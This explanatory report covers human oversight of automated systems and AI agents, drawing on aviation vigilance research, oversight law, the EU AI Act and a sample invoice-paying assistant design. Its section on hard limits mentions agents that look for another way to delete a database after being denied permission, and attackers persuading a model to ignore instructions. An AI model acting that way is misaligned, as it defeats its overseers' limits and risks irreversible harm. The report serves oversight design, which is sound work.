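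Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, a far larger share than most users would see. If only 10 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing short descriptions with consequence statements would stop about three more unsafe actions. It would also take about 47 more hours of reading and lead people to refuse about 580 more safe actions. If a filter picked out the 500 riskiest requests, including all ten unsafe ones, using the statements only for those would stop just as many unsafe actions, with a little over two hours of extra reading and about 29 extra refusals. The statements therefore make more sense for a few risky requests than for every request, though people would probably miss more unsafe actions when such actions were rare.

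The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that traces where a file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked actions without asking anyone, one agent caused an unsafe effect in 5.0% of test runs, down from 43.3%.

### What passing tests leave unchecked

The silent-defect experiment showed that passing tests can mislead a reviewer in the same way as a harmless-looking request. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain what the passing tests establish and highlight the requirements they don't cover. For the club billing program, the agent might report that the tests covered approved and cancelled charges but not refunds. The programmer would then know to test refunds, which he wouldn't learn from a general reminder to be careful.

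Nobody tested this proposal in the experiment, and the list of what the tests missed could be incomplete. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the tests usually appear with the code. An agent that misread the rule on refunds could leave refunds out of both the tests and the list. It would be safer to make the list separately, working from the user's original instructions. Researchers could check this method by deliberately leaving something out of the tests and seeing whether the list includes it.

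Some evidence suggests that such lists could help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking an AI system's answers when checking took less effort or mistakes had worse consequences. But it warns that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Checking hours of work is much harder than checking one answer, and researchers have rarely tested whether findings about single answers apply to longer work.

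## Should safety depend on a person staying alert?

Planted faults, breaks and clearer approval requests are all meant to keep the operator attentive. Some researchers and engineers think designers should stop relying on attention, because even skilled and willing people lose it. But a person may be the only safeguard against a failure that nobody foresaw.

### Pilots on monitoring duty

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on because of a burned-out bulb. They did not notice the aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots formally responsible for monitoring the flight. That pilot must call out certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends.

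In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots at this job in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each monitored three descents of about 16 minutes and had nine altitudes to call out.

Pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine. They made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring. Even so, 20 of the 35 misses happened when the pilot had no other visible task.

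About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight. With the automation flying the aircraft, their minds wandered in 41% of reports when they were the monitoring pilot and 21% when they were the pilot in charge of flying. They seemed to have some control over when their minds wandered. When the descent left gaps between altitude assignments, 32 of 38 unrelated thoughts came during those gaps. But when it left few gaps, their minds still wandered and they missed more callouts.

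The aircraft may have been at the right altitude when a pilot missed a callout, and the second pilot was under instructions not to volunteer help, so the 25% figure does not measure how often real crews overlook something dangerous. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a summary of the study, suggests that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however carefully employers select or train them. But the paper itself suggests that pilots could manage interruptions and mind-wandering better, perhaps with reminders or training, though the study tested neither.

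### Rules that require a human overseer

If people oversee machines poorly, requiring human oversight may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after examining 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world.

Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around this restriction by having someone approve every result without reading it. Others let officials override the machine, but Green cites evidence that people often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the word.

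Green's second criticism is that these rules reassure the public without fixing the algorithm. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but defended it against critics as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if judges aren't allowed to let it change a sentence, and that if they are, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that purpose.

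Much of Green's evidence comes from tools that give advice about individual people and are often wrong, so it is weaker evidence about machines that rarely fail. His examples also do not measure whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms. But the false reassurance he describes is a familiar problem. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

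### Blame for the nearest person

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she complains that headlines about "human error" drew attention away from the designers of the control room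 and the managers who had ignored recurring faults.

Green describes a later case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Recent outages at Amazon raised a similar question. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an Amazon coding agent triggered outages after engineers let it make changes with little oversight. A commentator at Last Week in AWS accused the company of defending its AI's reputation more than its engineers'. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes outages in which Amazon lost orders. The company said the root cause of one was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. On Elish's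 account, an investigator should also ask who let the wiki go out of date and who let the agent rely on it.

### Amazon's position on human review

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in 2026 that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He gives no figures, and Amazon sells agents, so it benefits commercially if customers feel able to use them with fewer approvals. But his claim fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

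Amazon still uses human review. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from its cloud business, AWS, recommends that a person make the final decision on actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions, and that companies stop asking for approval of routine ones. AWS also recommends that a person approve an agent's code before it goes into live use. According to Wharton, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI after the outages.

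AWS suggests giving an agent more freedom once people have a record of consistently agreeing with it. This could go wrong in the situation that worries Brandwine, where someone approves everything without reading it. That person will agree with the agent every time, so their agreement is no evidence that the agent is reliable. AWS also wants companies to record the outcomes, which would help if someone other than the approver checks them.

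### What people add

An automated safeguard can check only for problems its designers anticipated, or similar ones. People sometimes notice others. The Royal Majesty's lookouts and the utility that phoned FirstEnergy both noticed trouble that the automation had not reported. In both cases the person who received the report dismissed it, so these examples also support the sceptics.

People also have information that the machine lacks. A child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which families to investigate. Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. AWS acknowledges that a person may pause when something seems odd, whereas an agent may not recognize an unwritten limit.

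A person can explain a decision and face consequences for it. Brandwine notes that people, unlike agents, fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Despite his criticism, Green rejects removing human oversight. He wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that any planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

Only some of these benefits require someone to watch all the time. To catch an unforeseen failure, a person has to look before it does serious harm, which may mean within seconds for a car or an aircraft near the ground. The Royal Majesty's crew had more than a day, so an occasional proper check would have been enough.

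Outside knowledge is mostly useful at particular moments, such as when someone sets the machine's limits or reviews its results. When an outside report arrives unexpectedly, as happened at FirstEnergy, someone must be able to take it seriously and stop the machine, but that person doesn't need to watch a screen constantly.

Accountability doesn't require constant watching. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, and the logs show which agent acted on whose behalf. This is fair if that person chose the agent's permissions and had time to test it. If a manager chose the permissions and told an engineer to switch the agent on, the engineer could become another crumple zone.

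### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The current text of *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

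They must also be able to remain aware that people may tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the rule is considered disproportionate, so police could be exempt in a case like the Detroit arrest.

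Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

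There is little reason to expect that knowing about automation bias will reduce it much. In the life-support simulation, instructions to verify every diagnosis did not stop people from accepting a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes include tiredness, workload and screen design, none of which changes because an operator knows about the bias. The Act's article on awareness places this duty on the system's maker, but the employer controls the workload. Another article of the Act requires employers to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias.

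Laux and Ruschemeier fear that makers will try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the instructions. They argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Enforcing this would be hard, because one bad decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, and in a field such as hiring, people may disagree about the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look for signs such as suspiciously quick approvals. Planted faults could provide more direct evidence.

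### Safeguards that need less attention

No safeguard removes people entirely, but some let them choose when to pay attention.

| Safeguard | What it still needs from a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Finding the error while there is time to undo it | Some harm can't be undone |
| Hard limits | Setting the limits and deciding on exceptions | Harmful actions can stay within the limits |
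| Independent second check | Settling disagreements | Both checks may use the same faulty evidence |
| Random audits | Examining a small sample carefully | They usually miss rare errors |
| Scheduled tests of the monitor | Running the test and restoring normal operation | They cover only the failures someone thought to test |

Hard limits work best when they are enforced outside the agent. An attacker may be able to persuade an AI model to ignore an instruction, as AWS notes, but not to bypass a block that the model cannot change. A limit should cover every route to the harm. Brandwine describes agents that look for another way to delete a database when told they lack permission.

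The value of random audits depends on how common the errors are. If an auditor examines a fraction f of all cases, and k of the cases contain errors, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

An audit of 5% of cases has an 87% chance of including at least one error if there are 40, but only a 5% chance if there is one. The chance of finding an error is somewhat lower because the auditor also has to recognize it.

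Scheduled tests reveal failed monitors, but a test can also cause a failure. Two days before the accident at Three Mile Island, workers finished a routine test but left valves closed, blocking a backup supply of cooling water. No indicator in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A test should therefore end with someone confirming that the system is working normally again.

### An assistant that pays invoices

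Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a month, and an AI assistant reads them, matches them to orders and pays them. If a clerk had to approve every financial transaction, the clerk would face the flood of routine requests that AWS warns against, and at one minute each, the approvals would take more than 33 hours a month. The company could instead choose a safeguard for each main risk.

| Risk | Safeguard | What a person does |
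|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends new bank details for a real supplier | The assistant can pay only accounts on a list it cannot change | Phones the supplier on a known number before changing the list |
| A large payment is wrong | The payment system holds any payment that would take a supplier's daily total above $10,000 | Compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record |
| The assistant pays an invoice twice | A separate program compares each new payment with past ones and holds likely duplicates for a day | Decides whether to cancel them |
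| The assistant miscalculates the tax on some invoices | A random audit of 100 invoices a month | Recalculates the tax from the original documents |
| The duplicate check stops working | A weekly test with a fake duplicate invoice that the bank cannot pay | Confirms that the warning arrived, then removes the fake |
| A supplier bills for work it never did | A monthly list of payments for each manager | Questions any payment for work they did not receive |

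The limit applies to a supplier's daily total so that the assistant cannot get around it by splitting a large payment into small ones. If 40 payments a month exceed the limit and each takes ten minutes to check, and each audited invoice takes six minutes, the clerk spends just under 17 hours a month on the two jobs. That is less time than approving every invoice would take, and the clerk looks at each of those invoices much more closely.

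Some errors would still get through. If the assistant gets the tax wrong on 2% of invoices, the monthly audit has an 87% chance of including at least one such invoice. The audit would probably miss a single false invoice for $900 from an approved supplier, so the managers also receive a list. They know whether the work took place and can read the list when they have time.

The company should also name someone with the authority to change the limits and switch the assistant off. It can reasonably hold that person responsible for how the system works, but not a clerk who only releases held payments.

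A daily cap on what the assistant can pay without approval would limit the company's losses when nobody is watching. If the cap is $50,000 and the assistant goes wrong on Saturday morning, it can pay out at most $100,000 over the weekend, and up to $50,000 more on Monday before someone checks. A company that could not afford to lose $150,000 would need a lower cap or a weekend check.
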